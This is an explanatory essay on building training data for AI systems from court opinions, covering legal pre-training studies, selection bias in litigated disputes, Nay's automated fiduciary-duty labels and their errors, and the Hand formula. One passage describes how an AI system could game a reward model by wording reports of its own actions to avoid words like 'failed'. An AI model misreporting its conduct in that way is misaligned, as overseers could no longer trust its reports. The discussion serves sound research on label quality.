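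The team tested whether pre-training on legal text helps. They started with BERT, a Google language model from before the chatbot era that had learned from books and Wikipedia. They trained one version on 90% of a collection of 3.4 million court decisions from 1965 onwards and kept the rest to make the questions. A second version also had a vocabulary of legal terms. They trained a third version on Wikipedia for just as long, to rule out extra training alone as the cause of any gain.

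On CaseHOLD, the Wikipedia version scored 0.623, the legal version 0.680, and the version with the legal vocabulary 0.695. A law student who tried a pilot version of the test got 94% right. The advantage of legal pre-training shrank as the researchers added more questions for fine-tuning.

Another task in the same study, finding potentially unfair clauses in 50 online consumer contracts, is closer to applying a standard. Under the European directive that defines unfairness, a clause that was not individually negotiated is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. The legal version scored 0.750, slightly below the Wikipedia version's 0.773, and the version with the legal vocabulary scored slightly above both, at 0.787. Zheng and colleagues explain this by saying that court decisions contain relatively little of the language used in consumer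 contracts. Annotators rather than judges labelled the clauses, so the result does not show how well a model would predict a court's view of good faith. But it suggests that training on millions of opinions may not be enough to improve a model's judgements about conduct those opinions seldom describe.

CaseHOLD measures whether a model can recognize what a court decided. A model could do well by matching legal vocabulary and still be unable to judge whether a store should have found a puddle on its floor.

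### Learning when to withhold a name

Henderson and colleagues tested whether a model could learn an unwritten practice from the Pile of Law. American courts usually name the people in a case, but sometimes let them use a pseudonym such as Jane Doe, for example when someone alleges a sexual assault. Judges weigh the circumstances of each request. The decision is open-ended, like deciding whether someone took reasonable care, although it concerns how to write about a person.

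In the first test, the researchers used decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which names some applicants and gives only initials for others. They hid the words that referred to the applicant and trained a small model to predict from the rest of the paragraph whether the board had used a name or initials. It scored about 80% on held-out examples. They then added a sentence to each of a set of short biographies and ran the model on them. Sentences about seeking asylum or suffering torture made the model more likely to predict initials, and sentences about committing a crime made it less likely. This matches federal regulations, which protect information about asylum and torture claims but allow disclosure in connection with criminal proceedings.

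The second test used about 500 paragraphs from court opinions that contained Jane Doe or Jane Roe, and compared the pseudonym with 100 ordinary names in each one. A model pre-trained on the Pile of Law favoured the pseudonym more strongly than a standard BERT model did. It also favoured Jane Doe slightly more in ordinary biographies, which needed no pseudonym, but that bias was too small to explain the whole difference.

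These results support part of Nay's argument, because the models learned a pattern that judges and officials had followed case by case. But each paragraph contained either a name or a pseudonym, so the pattern was visible in the text. By contrast, an opinion about a spill may describe the staff's conduct on one page and assess it many pages later, and sometimes the court never decides whether the staff were careless.

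Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The base version of BERT has 110 million parameters, while Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion each. They used a selection from the Common Pile, which includes court opinions, scientific papers, computer code and web pages. Such general models may already have been trained on much of the case law that once set a specialized model apart, so the BERT results do not show whether a specialized model would beat a current general one.

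### Choosing what to train on

Nay suggests that developers who cannot use everything ask whether each item teaches facts or legal reasoning, and whether more information could reduce its uncertainty.

A system trained on Florida's statute on spills would mostly learn a fact, namely what a shopper must prove there. *Peterson* also contains a fact, that Illinois has no fixed ten-minute rule, but Posner's reasoning about patrols is more valuable for training. A system can look up a fact when it needs one, and a stored fact goes out of date when the law changes. Reasoning is harder to look up because the system has to apply it to circumstances that no document describes.

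Training on more Illinois cases can resolve a model's uncertainty about whether Illinois has a ten-minute rule. It would help much less with predicting what a jury would decide in *Cruz*, where Hamilton thought the evidence could support a verdict for either side. If a developer labels such a case as a win or a loss, the model may learn to make confident predictions where lawyers are uncertain. A probability would be a more accurate label, but the developer would have to estimate it because the opinion does not give one.

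## Which disputes end in a written opinion

Cases as uncertain as *Cruz* are probably much more common in collections of opinions than among spills in general, because most spill disputes end before a judge writes about them.

### Where disputes drop out

Suppose a shopper slips in a grocery store. If she isn't hurt, or blames herself, she makes no claim. If she complains, the store or its insurer may pay her medical bill, and nobody else learns the terms. Her dispute appears in court statistics only if she files a lawsuit.

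Around two-thirds of American lawsuits settle, according to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee's review of research on which disputes go to trial. In other countries the rate is often 20% or lower. Some of the suits that don't settle end because the defendant never responds or the judge dismisses the claim.

In the year to 30 September 2025, 407,379 civil cases ended in the federal trial courts, and only 1,681 (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. One category of personal injury suits makes up 40% of the total and hardly ever goes to trial, but excluding it raises the share only to about 0.6%. In 1990 the share was 4.3% (U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10* gives the figures since then).

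Juries heard 1,182 of the 1,681 trials, and they normally give no reasons. Judges heard the other 499 alone. A federal judge who tries a case alone must set out findings and conclusions, and so must rule directly on whether the conduct met the standard. These decisions are therefore especially useful for training, but there are few of them. Pretrial rulings, like those the stores won in *Reid* and *Peterson*, are a larger source of opinions.

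The losing side may appeal. U.S. Courts' *Table B-1* shows 40,411 federal appeals that ended in the same year, 14,442 of them without a ruling on the merits. If related appeals are counted together, courts decided 24,318 on the merits. U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* shows that 3,420 of these ended in a published opinion with reasons, while 85.9% ended in an "unpublished" ruling. Courts put most of the unpublished rulings online and gave reasons in nearly 20,000 of them, but these rulings don't bind later courts. Another 1,157 rulings came with no comment. The figures include criminal and prisoners' appeals, so only some of these rulings concern standards of private conduct.

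The share of appeals that end in a published opinion also varies by region. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, decided nearly five times as many appeals as the Seventh but published only 405 opinions, compared with the Seventh's 338. Training only on published opinions would therefore give Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the states in the Seventh Circuit, more weight than their share of appeals.

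The usual account is that judges concentrate on appeals that raise important issues, while legal staff draft unpublished decisions in routine ones. McAlister (2023) describes this account but disputes part of it. If the account is even roughly right, published opinions contain more hard cases than unpublished ones.

### Why clear cases tend to settle

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein argued that disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, the parties usually settle clear cases and try the ones that could go either way. Klerman and Lee, who later proved several of the article's claims, think the model fits negligence well.

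Spill disputes can be modeled as points on a line, ordered by how little care the store took. The legal standard is also a point on that line. The shopper wins if her case lies at or beyond the standard, and otherwise the store wins. Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate, with random error, where their case lies.

The shopper won't accept less than she expects to gain from a trial after its extra cost, and the store won't pay more than it expects to lose, including its own extra cost. If her minimum is higher than the store's maximum, they go to trial. This happens when

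P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J,

where P_p is the shopper's estimate of her chance of winning, P_d is the store's estimate of the same chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the damages.

Suppose the damages are $100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement. They go to trial only if their estimates of the shopper's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the store places the case one standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) further in its own favour than the shopper does. If she places it exactly on the legal standard, she puts her chance at 50% and the store puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If she places it two standard deviations on the store's side, she puts her chance at about 2% and the store puts it at 0.1%. They disagree about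 the facts as much as before, but the gap is now about two points, so a settlement suits them both. The gap is also small when the store was plainly careless, and those cases settle too.

As the parties' estimates become more accurate, only cases very close to the standard go to trial. About half fall on each side, so plaintiffs win about 50% of trials however careful stores generally are. If a court made the standard stricter, the parties would start to settle the cases that had become clear and try the ones that had become close, and plaintiffs would still win about half. Priest and Klein concluded that win rates are weak evidence of the legal standard or the quality of the claims.

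### Objections and evidence

Priest and Klein's prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of trials has held up worse than their claim that trials are an unrepresentative sample. The prediction assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate the outcome very accurately, in which case almost nobody would go to trial. Priest and Klein thought this was close to reality because only about 1% of cases were tried. They inferred that the other 99% settled, overlooking the many cases that judges decide without a trial.

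With a settlement rate of two-thirds, selection is only partial and win rates carry some information. Klerman and Lee cite a study of employment discrimination cases by Siegelman and Donohue, who expected people to bring weaker claims in recessions, when new jobs are scarce. Plaintiffs did win less often at trial in those periods, which would not have happened if the parties had settled all the clear cases. Waldfogel found win rates very close to 50% where few cases went to trial and far from 50% where many did.

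A more serious objection for AI training is that one side often knows more than the other. A store knows what its employees did, while the shopper may have seen only the puddle. In models that allow for this, defendants who expect to lose tend to settle and those who expect to win tend to go to trial. Careful defendants are then overrepresented in tried cases, and Shavell proved that plaintiffs could win any proportion of those cases.

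The best evidence comes from medical malpractice, where Studdert and Mello asked experts to review the files of both settled and tried claims. Trials resolved 10% of the claims in which the experts found an error and 23% of those in which they found none. The cases that parties fight can also be the stronger ones for the accuser. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases the parties had fought, but only 37% in cases they had tried to settle. Helland, Klerman and Lee found little or no selection when they compared settlements with trial awards in New York City.

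Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, question whether clear cases settle. They used filings from 102,721 suits in 12 US states and trained a model to forecast from the documents filed so far whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. About a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third where the forecasts were least certain. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured uncertainty, since a nearly certain forecast is usually a forecast of a win or a loss. But they also suggest that defendants with no defence often fail to respond and that judges dismiss weak claims.

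Few clear disputes would produce a useful opinion, because a judgment against a defendant who never responded does little to show how courts apply the standard. Judges are more likely to give reasons when they dismiss a weak claim, so written opinions probably involve more defendants who were clearly careful than defendants who were clearly careless.

Two other findings support Priest and Klein's main idea. In Lera and colleagues' data, the cases that lasted longest were already harder to forecast at filing. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court material and estimated the chance of reversal for each case in one later term. Few estimates were close to 0 or 100%, and the average was about 65%. This is a small test, and the court is unusual because the justices choose which cases to hear.

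### What a model would learn

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 spill disputes are close, and that 20% of the close disputes and 1% of the clear ones lead to a written opinion. The close disputes then produce 200 opinions and the clear ones 90, so close disputes make up 69% of the opinions but only 10% of all disputes.

The proportion of careless stores also changes. The table is based on the assumption that the store was careful in 8,000 of the clear disputes and in half of the close ones.

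| Type of dispute | Disputes | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Store clearly careful | 8,000 | 80 |
| Close, store careful enough | 500 | 100 |
| Close, store careless | 500 | 100 |
| Store clearly careless | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 |

The store was careless in 15% of the disputes but in 38% of the opinions. Both figures are far higher than the rate of carelessness in stores generally, because on most days nobody slips or complains. A model that used 38% as its starting point would greatly overestimate how often ordinary shopkeepers are careless.

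Forecasts of Supreme Court decisions show this kind of error in practice. The party that asks the Court to hear a case wins nearly 68% of the time, because the justices mostly take cases where they see a plausible reason to reverse (*The Judge Variable* (2025)). Stiglitz's model learned to predict reversals, and it correctly predicted only one of six unanimous decisions to uphold the lower court and neither of the two 5–4 decisions to uphold. Stiglitz thinks it defaults to reversal when the case gives only a weak signal. That default is sensible for cases the Court has agreed to hear but would work badly for lower-court rulings in general.

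A model that uses the facts of each case can avoid some of this error. If the chance of an opinion depends only on facts that the opinion reports, the mix of cases is unrepresentative, but courts' answers on any given set of facts are still a fair sample. The model could correctly learn how courts treat a ten-minute-old spill in a quiet store. The answers become skewed if the parties settle because of facts that never reach an opinion. If stores settled whenever a witness saw an employee step around the puddle, the remaining cases would make stores look more careful than they were.

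Close cases help a model learn where the boundary lies. It would learn little about what ordinary care requires from a spill that had been on the floor for a minute or all day, and much more from the ten minutes in *Reid* and the 28 in *Cruz*. But judges are also more likely to disagree about close cases. Lera and colleagues found that details about the facts, similar cases, judges and lawyers made forecasts up to nine points more accurate in easier cases but no more accurate in the hardest ones. They could not tell whether this was because the law was unsettled or because the filings left out something important. A model trained on opinions has the advantage of seeing the facts as the judge described them.

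The lawful conduct in opinions is often only just lawful, which is also a problem for a system that acts on what it has learned. The store in *Reid* won, but a store whose staff mopped up the milkshake at once would never have been in court. A system rewarded for doing what courts have approved might learn to take the least care that wins a lawsuit. It may have learned better practice from the manuals and other ordinary text in its pre-training, but a score learned only from opinions might not be higher for that practice.

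### Filling the gaps

One remedy is to weight each opinion by the inverse of its chance of being written. In the example, a clear case would count 100 times and a close one five times, which restores the original proportions. However, the 90 opinions in clear cases would then carry 90% of the weight. A standard formula for weighted samples divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, the 290 opinions would be equivalent to only about 110 equally weighted ones.

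Real developers would also have to estimate those chances. Dockets like the ones Lera and colleagues used could help them do this for lawsuits, although the team had to count a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff when the docket recorded only a dismissal. Dockets don't cover disputes that never became lawsuits, and weighting the opinions can't make up for a kind of conduct that appears in none of them.

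Unpublished rulings are an easy source of additional clear cases, though someone still thought each one worth appealing. Developers could also add records of ordinary conduct, such as stores' inspection logs, labeled as acceptable. The labels would sometimes be wrong, because a store that never inspects its floors may go months before anyone falls, and some people who are hurt don't sue.

Lawyers could instead write easy cases on both sides of the line, such as an employee who sees a broken jar and leaves it there for an hour. Reviewers would rarely disagree about the label, so each case would be quick to check. These labels would lack a court's authority, which was Nay's reason for preferring court decisions, but that matters less when nobody disputes the answer. The greater danger is that invented cases are tidier than real ones and a model learns to recognize their style. Studdert and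 Mello's method avoids this because their experts assessed real files, including settled ones, but a developer using it would need access to confidential records and would have to pay the experts.

The most promising approach is to train on opinions for conduct near the boundary of a legal standard and on expert-labelled cases for conduct further to either side. Developers would also need a separate test on ordinary conduct, because held-out opinions underrepresent it just as the training opinions do and so would not expose the error.

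## Turning an opinion into labelled examples

An opinion may discuss a dozen acts by several people, and the judge may assess some of them only in passing. To train on the opinion, a developer has to pick out the acts, describe the circumstances of each, and label it with the court's assessment. Nay automated this work in 2023 to build his test set and described the method in enough detail for others to check it.

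### From 18,000 opinions to 500

Nay chose fiduciary duty as his standard. The legal research company Fastcase supplied the full text of more than 18,000 opinions that mentioned a breach of that duty, all issued by US federal trial courts and state courts between January 2018 and December 2022. He kept the 1,000 that discussed fiduciary duties most extensively.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then its newest language model, converted these opinions into examples. The opinions were too long for the model to process at once, so a program fed it one passage at a time and kept a short record of what had come before. The model's instructions were to leave out material such as discussion of other cases and to write a chronological series of steps. Each step was a state-action-reward example about something the alleged fiduciary or someone connected to it had done, with the court's assessment recorded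 as a "legal reward". The model then revised its results to make them more concise and accurate.

Nay also asked the model to assess its output, and he discarded the opinions where it did not express confidence that the result described real fiduciary obligations. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each, so the set contained several thousand examples.

He printed all the steps from one opinion, in a case where employees of M&T Bank, a regional US bank, had sued over their retirement plan. In the fifth step, the state is that the employees accuse the plan's fiduciaries of choosing particular funds over cheaper, otherwise equivalent ones. The action is that the bank offered its own higher-cost mutual funds instead of collective trusts, which are pooled investments that banks or trust companies run. The legal reward is "negative" for M&T Bank.

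The model also labelled the bank "negative" for adding six expensive, poorly performing funds, for leaving employees in costlier funds than necessary, for failing to review the trustees' performance, and for failing to monitor the plan's investments. It labelled only the first step "unsure", in which the bank appointed or removed members of the committee that ran the plan.

### The scores and the design of the test

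To test a model, Nay gave it the state and the action and asked it to predict the reward as positive, negative or unsure. He scored only the examples with a positive or negative label. The two labels were about equally common, so a model that always answered "negative" would have scored about 50%.

He tested three OpenAI models and gave them no worked examples. Curie, a small model from 2020, scored 27%, text-davinci-002 scored 73%, and its successor, text-davinci-003, scored 78%. He also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and text-davinci-003 scored 81% on the answers it rated above 50. All three models are long out of date, so the scores now matter less than the design of the test.

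Nay dropped the examples labelled "unsure", but the models could still give that answer, and it always counted as wrong. A model that answered "unsure" a fifth of the time and got 90% of the rest right would score 72%, less than a model that never answered "unsure" and was right 75% of the time. Random guessing among three answers would score 33% rather than 50%, so Curie's 27% is not as far below chance as it looks. Curie may have had more trouble with the format than with the law, since it could not produce a confidence rating at all.

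Text-davinci-003 wrote the labels and also scored highest on them. If it tended to assume that a bank selling its own expensive funds to its employees had done wrong, it could have made the same mistake when it labelled the opinion and when it predicted the label, and the test would have counted the match as a correct answer. The 73% for text-davinci-002 is a weak check on this because the same company built both models. Nay called the results provisional. Paralegals were still reviewing the examples, and he planned to release the data after they had corrected it.

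He also described the newer models as relatively well calibrated. When a calibrated model reports 70% confidence, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. A rise in accuracy from 78% to 81% above a single confidence cut-off is consistent with good calibration but is very little evidence for it.

Finally, the models may have seen the cases before. The opinions are public, and the legal press had covered the M&T case since 2018. Nay pointed out that the models could not have memorized the answers because his examples were not on the internet, but a model could still have used information about a case from its training data. The opinions he used run to December 2022, a month after the release of text-davinci-003, so he could have tested for memorization by comparing that model's scores on older opinions with its scores on opinions published after its training data ended.

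### Descriptions that contain the answer

The wording of an action can also reveal its label. A reader who knows no law could guess how a court viewed a bank that "failed to monitor" its employees' investments. The action in each of the five negative M&T steps includes "failed", "expensive", "costlier" or "higher-cost", and the "unsure" step contains none of these words. A program that searched for them would label all five correctly. Such words are easy to find after seeing the labels, so a fair test would choose them using half of the data and run the search on the other half.

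Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how clues to the outcome affect prediction, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears workplace disputes. The input for each claim was a short description and a summary of the facts, which a language model had written under instructions to leave out the outcome. Experts still found clues to the outcome in 25.6% of the test claims, and nearly all of the standard models trained for the study did better on those claims than on the rest.

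The team then took their best simple model, which predicted outcomes from 5,000 three-word phrases, and had a language model pick out 200 phrases that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A model trained on those 200 phrases alone scored 56.07, compared with 62.27 for the model trained on all 5,000. The score, out of 100, is an average over wins, losses and other outcomes that counts rare outcomes as much as common ones. Legal experts who saw the same inputs scored about 51. When the team retrained the model without the 200 phrases, it scored 61.62, almost as high as with them.

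That last result is encouraging, but the list of phrases was rough. A law professor checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with the language model on only 53% of them, so many clues probably stayed in. Some phrases on the list may also be harmless. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" counted towards a win, but it looks like part of the name of a claim for unpaid wages, which may succeed more often than other claims.

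Labels from official court databases can leak in a cruder way, when the documents themselves state the answer. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) used these labels to test models on tasks such as identifying what kind of document a court had issued. A keyword search got 96% right on Dutch decisions, where always choosing the most common answer would get 50%. When he masked the label names, one model's score on that task fell from 100% to 52%. He recommends that anyone who builds such a test report the score of a keyword search and the scores of several models on masked text.

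One of his tasks is closer to Nay's. Models received only the facts section of French decisions and had to choose among seven outcomes. Seven of the models were right between 30% and 41% of the time, while always choosing the most common outcome would have been right 32% of the time. Most of the decisions came from France's highest civil and criminal court, which reviews points of law, so the facts alone may not have been enough to predict the outcomes.

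*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) criticized studies that predict outcomes from the text of final judgments, because that text includes the verdict.

The leak matters even more for Nay's purpose than for forecasting, because he wants to use the labels as rewards. A reward model trained on these descriptions could learn to give low scores to descriptions that contain the word "failed". An AI system that described its own actions to that model could then raise its score by reporting that it "kept the existing funds" when it had failed to replace bad ones.

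### What the judge decided about M&T Bank

Nay's example comes from *In re: M&T Bank Corporation ERISA Litigation* (2018), an opinion of the federal trial court for the Western District of New York. ERISA is the federal statute that governs workplace retirement plans and makes the people who run them fiduciaries. Chief Judge Frank Geraci was ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which defendants ask the judge at the start of a lawsuit to end it because the complaint would not justify a remedy even if everything in it were true. Geraci therefore had to accept the employees' factual allegations and decide only whether they made the claims plausible. He had no evidence to weigh and took his account of the facts, including the words "expensive, poor-performing", from the complaint.

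| Action in Nay's example | Label for the bank | What Geraci decided |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed or removed committee members | Unsure | This did not make the bank a fiduciary |
| Added six expensive funds of its own | Negative | The defendants conceded that this allegation stated a claim; he declined, for now, to find that part of it came too late |
| Left employees in costlier funds | Negative | The claim could proceed; the defendants' reasons were a question for later |
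| Failed to review the trustees' performance | Negative, for the bank and its board | Dismissed against the bank; could proceed against the board |
| Offered its own mutual funds instead of cheaper trusts | Negative | The claim could proceed |
| Failed to monitor the plan's investments | Negative | The claim could proceed as part of the dispute over costlier funds |

All five negative labels name M&T Bank, but Geraci dismissed every claim that the bank had breached a fiduciary duty. The employees had argued that the bank was responsible because its board chose the committee. They relied on the doctrine that makes employers liable for what their employees do at work, which courts in that region do not apply to ERISA. "Positive" would also be the wrong label, because Geraci decided that the standard did not apply to the bank, without approving its conduct. The employees kept a separate claim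 about dealings between the plan and companies connected with it.

The labels suit the committee a little better, but its "negative" label means only that the allegations were plausible. Geraci wrote that the evidence might well show that the defendants had prudent reasons for choosing the more expensive share class.

The example's third step is also faulty, because it takes the state from an allegation about share classes and the action from a different allegation about collective trusts. In the fourth step, the action is the board's failure to review the trustees, but the opinion doesn't describe how the board supervised anyone, so rewording the step wouldn't fix it. The employees had inferred poor supervision from the high fees, and Geraci thought it was too early to say what supervision the law required.

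The case did not go to trial. According to Law360's case timeline, *In re: M&T Bank Corporation ERISA Litigation*, the employees asked in March 2019 to sue on behalf of more than 21,000 members of the plan, and a magistrate judge gave a settlement preliminary approval in April 2020. PLANSPONSOR's *M&T Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million to Settle Self-Dealing Suit* reported that the bank or its insurers would pay $20.85 million. A settlement of this kind does not decide whether anyone breached a duty.

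A similar dispute did reach trial. Members of New York University's retirement plans alleged that the fiduciaries had failed to monitor the plans' funds diligently and had let the plans pay excessive fees. After an eight-day trial without a jury, Judge Katherine Forrest found some "troubling" deficiencies but ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved a breach, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *The Recent NYU ERISA Decision and Best Practices for ERISA Fiduciaries* (2018). A program like Nay's could label a failure to monitor as negative in the M&T case and positive in the NYU case. The labels would differ because the lawsuits had reached different stages, but a model trained on them would tie the difference to the facts.

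Judges sometimes refuse to dismiss a suit for reasons unrelated to the defendant's conduct. In 2015 a judge in Massachusetts let a suit against the insurer MassMutual continue because an appeals court's decision in a different case might soon be overturned. Groom Law Group's *Proprietary Funds Litigation Chart* (2019), which tracks suits over companies' own funds, includes that ruling. The chart has separate columns for motions to dismiss, summary judgment, and the final settlement or judgment, so a lawyer using it is unlikely to confuse these stages.

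### One spill at four stages

The same problem arises with any standard. Suppose a shopper slips on orange juice in a supermarket and sues. She says the juice had been there for 25 minutes, and the store says five.

The store moves to dismiss. If juice lay in a busy aisle for 25 minutes, a claim of carelessness is plausible, so the judge denies the motion. He has not decided how long the juice was there. If she had alleged only that there was juice and she fell, he might have dismissed the complaint, but the dismissal would not have meant the store was careful.

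The two sides then exchange evidence, and the store asks for summary judgment. One witness remembers seeing the juice well before the fall, and the store's inspection log has a gap. The judge denies the motion because a reasonable jury could find the store careless. Cruz won this kind of ruling against Costco.

At trial the jury finds for the store. The shopper had the burden of proof, so she had to persuade the jurors that her claim was more likely true than not. The verdict doesn't show why she lost. The jurors may have thought that the store was careless only if the juice had been there for 25 minutes, and that there was a 45% chance it had. Or they may have believed her about the time and thought that leaving it there for 25 minutes was acceptable.

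She appeals, and the appeals court upholds the verdict because a reasonable jury could have reached it. Appeals judges defer heavily to juries, leaving a verdict in place even if they would have decided differently. Suppose that 60 out of 100 reasonable juries would have found this store careless. Her jury was one of the other 40, and the appeals court would have upheld the opposite verdict too.

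| Stage | Result | Label a simple program might attach | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | Denied | Careless | The allegations, if true, make a plausible claim |
| Summary judgment | Denied | Careless | A reasonable jury could find the store careless |
| Jury trial | Store wins | Careful | The shopper did not persuade this jury |
| Appeal | Verdict upheld | Careful | A reasonable jury could have reached this verdict |

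A program that recorded who won each time would produce four examples from the same spill, two with the store labelled careless and two with it labelled careful.

Some pretrial rulings are better evidence than others of whether a store's conduct was acceptable. The Seventh Circuit's ruling for Kohl's in *Reid* is strong evidence that the store's conduct was acceptable, because the court concluded that no reasonable jury could find it careless. Appeals judges review summary judgment without deferring to the trial judge, so the conclusion was their own. In *Zuppardi*, Wal-Mart won because nobody could show how long the puddle had been there, so the ruling is little evidence of whether its staff were careful. Labelling both cases "store won" would lose this difference.

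### A record that includes the stage

A more useful record would describe the circumstances and the act in neutral words, say who acted, and give the court, date, stage of the case, issue, burden of proof and degree of deference. Two of the rulings would look like this.

| Field | M&T, costlier share classes | *Reid*, milkshake |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, New York | Seventh Circuit, applying Illinois law |
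| Date | 11 September 2018 | 2008 |
| Stage | Motion to dismiss | Appeal after summary judgment |
| Issue | Do the allegations make it plausible that the fiduciaries chose these shares imprudently? | Could a reasonable jury find that staff should have discovered the spill? |
| Burden of proof | Employees, who need only plausible allegations at this stage | Shopper, who needs evidence that a jury could accept |
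| Deference | None; the judge assumes the allegations are true | None to the trial judge |
| Answer | Yes | No |

The burden of proof needs its own field because it can shift within a case. The M&T defendants had to prove their argument that an exemption covered their dealings with the plan, and the employees' claim survived partly because the exemption did not clearly apply on the face of the complaint. The deference field should distinguish an appeals court's deference to a trial court from the deference courts give to some decision-makers, such as company directors. The date lets a developer separate cases a model may have seen in training from newer ones.

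No published dataset appears to combine all these fields with an assessment of conduct, but several contain some of them. The closest for negligence is *AnnoCaseLaw* (Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues, 2025), in which law students marked more than 12,000 passages in 471 US negligence opinions, 119 of them from Illinois. They marked the facts, the outcome, the reasoning that applied the law to the facts, the relevant precedents, and the procedural history, which includes the standard an appeals court uses to review the decision below. A developer would still have to turn these passages into fields. The "facts" also include facts the court only assumed, which are not marked separately.

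Other datasets divide cases into issues, which the M&T opinion shows is necessary. *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026) contains 121,536 pairs from France's highest court. Each pair matches one ground of appeal with the court's answer, and each ground has its own outcome. The court reviews for legal errors, so rejecting a ground doesn't necessarily mean it approves of anyone's conduct. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a method for splitting a judgment into issues, each with a summary and its legal references.

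To record the stage of each case, Lera and colleagues had a language model read each filing and note how far the case had got, the status of any motions, whether more proceedings were likely, and who won if the case was over. From the note on further proceedings alone, a developer would have known not to treat the M&T ruling as final. Developers could check such notes against codes from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. *The New Pro Se* (2026) uses these codes to study people who sue without a lawyer. The codes record the stage at which a case ended, so they don't show the stage of an earlier ruling, but they can expose errors. If a case ended before the defendant had answered the complaint, a record that reports a verdict in it must be wrong.

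Language models could fill in most of these fields, with some checking. Franzone and colleagues tested how well 16 models could find the passages their students had marked. The best scored about 80 out of 100 on facts and on outcomes but only 57 on procedural history, which a developer would need to fill in the stage and the deference. Some of the gap may come from the students' marking, since only one student marked each opinion and the team did not measure how often two would have agreed. Filling in the stage is also easier than finding every sentence about it. Cost is not much of an obstacle. The team estimated that processing all 471 opinions would cost $1.07 with Gemma 4, a small open model, and $84.46 with Claude Opus 5.

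A language model could also flag labels that may be unreliable. The instructions for *ImmigrationReason* (2026), a dataset of US visa appeals, tell the model to add a note when a field is unreliable. Watson and colleagues show how to check the labels. They used a language model to label the training claims but tested only on 1,128 claims that human experts had labelled from the full judgments, which avoids the circularity in Nay's test.

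If each example records the stage of the case, a developer can train the model on the question that the court answered. Let q be the model's estimate of the probability that a reasonable jury would find the store careless. Training can apply the usual penalty of −log q after a jury verdict for the shopper and −log(1 − q) after a verdict for the store. Over many verdicts, q then approaches the rate at which juries find carelessness. After a ruling like *Cruz*, training should penalize the model only if q is close to zero, say below 5%, because Hamilton decided only that a jury could find Costco careless. After a ruling like *Reid*, it should push q towards zero. The developer has to choose the 5% threshold because courts don't attach a number to "reasonable jury".

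Under this method, the M&T opinion would produce several examples of allegations that are enough for a lawsuit to continue and one of an employer that was not a fiduciary, but none of a breach of duty. These examples would help a system that advises people on whether to sue, but they would give an AI financial adviser little guidance on which funds to buy.

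## Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Some of the best-known writers on negligence law think a calculation can settle what counts as reasonable care. If they were right, developers would have much less use for labelled opinions. Under the Hand formula, conduct is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, stated the formula in a case about a sunken barge.

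### The barge with nobody on board

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside her. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug checked the lines holding the six barges and cast off another line that was in the way, but they did the job carelessly and the barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom, and she soon sank.

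In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge was partly to blame for its loss. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore at five o'clock the afternoon before the accident and was still away 21 hours later. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking.

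He went through thirteen earlier decisions about unattended vessels, and they pointed in different directions. Judges had blamed one owner whose bargee went ashore for breakfast and excused another whose bargee spent a morning on his own business. Hand concluded that there could be no general rule. The owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omitted a precaution was liable if

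B < P × L.

Hand introduced the algebra with the word "possibly" and never put figures into it. He wrote that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that a bargee must go ashore at times. He decided only that this owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. The bargee had made up a story to explain his absence, which Hand took as evidence that he had no excuse. Hand left open whether a bargee must be aboard at night, and thought the custom of the harbour might settle it.

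The owner recovered in full for the collision, since a bargee could not have prevented it, but bore a third of the further damage from the sinking.

### Costing an inspection

Economists usually apply the formula to one additional step of precaution at a time. If x is the number of inspections a store carries out each day, the total daily cost of falls and inspections is

B(x) + P(x) × L.

The total cost of inspections and expected harm is lowest when one more inspection would cost as much as the harm it prevents, or B′(x) = −P′(x) × L. A store that inspects less than that is negligent.

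Suppose a store is open twelve hours a day, each inspection costs 75 cents in staff time, and halving the time between inspections halves the chance of a fall.

| Inspections | Daily cost | Daily chance of a fall | Total daily cost if a fall costs $30,000 | Total daily cost if a fall costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | $9 | 0.0005 | $24.00 | $34.00 |
| Every half hour | $18 | 0.00025 | $25.50 | $30.50 |
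| Every quarter of an hour | $36 | 0.000125 | $39.75 | $42.25 |

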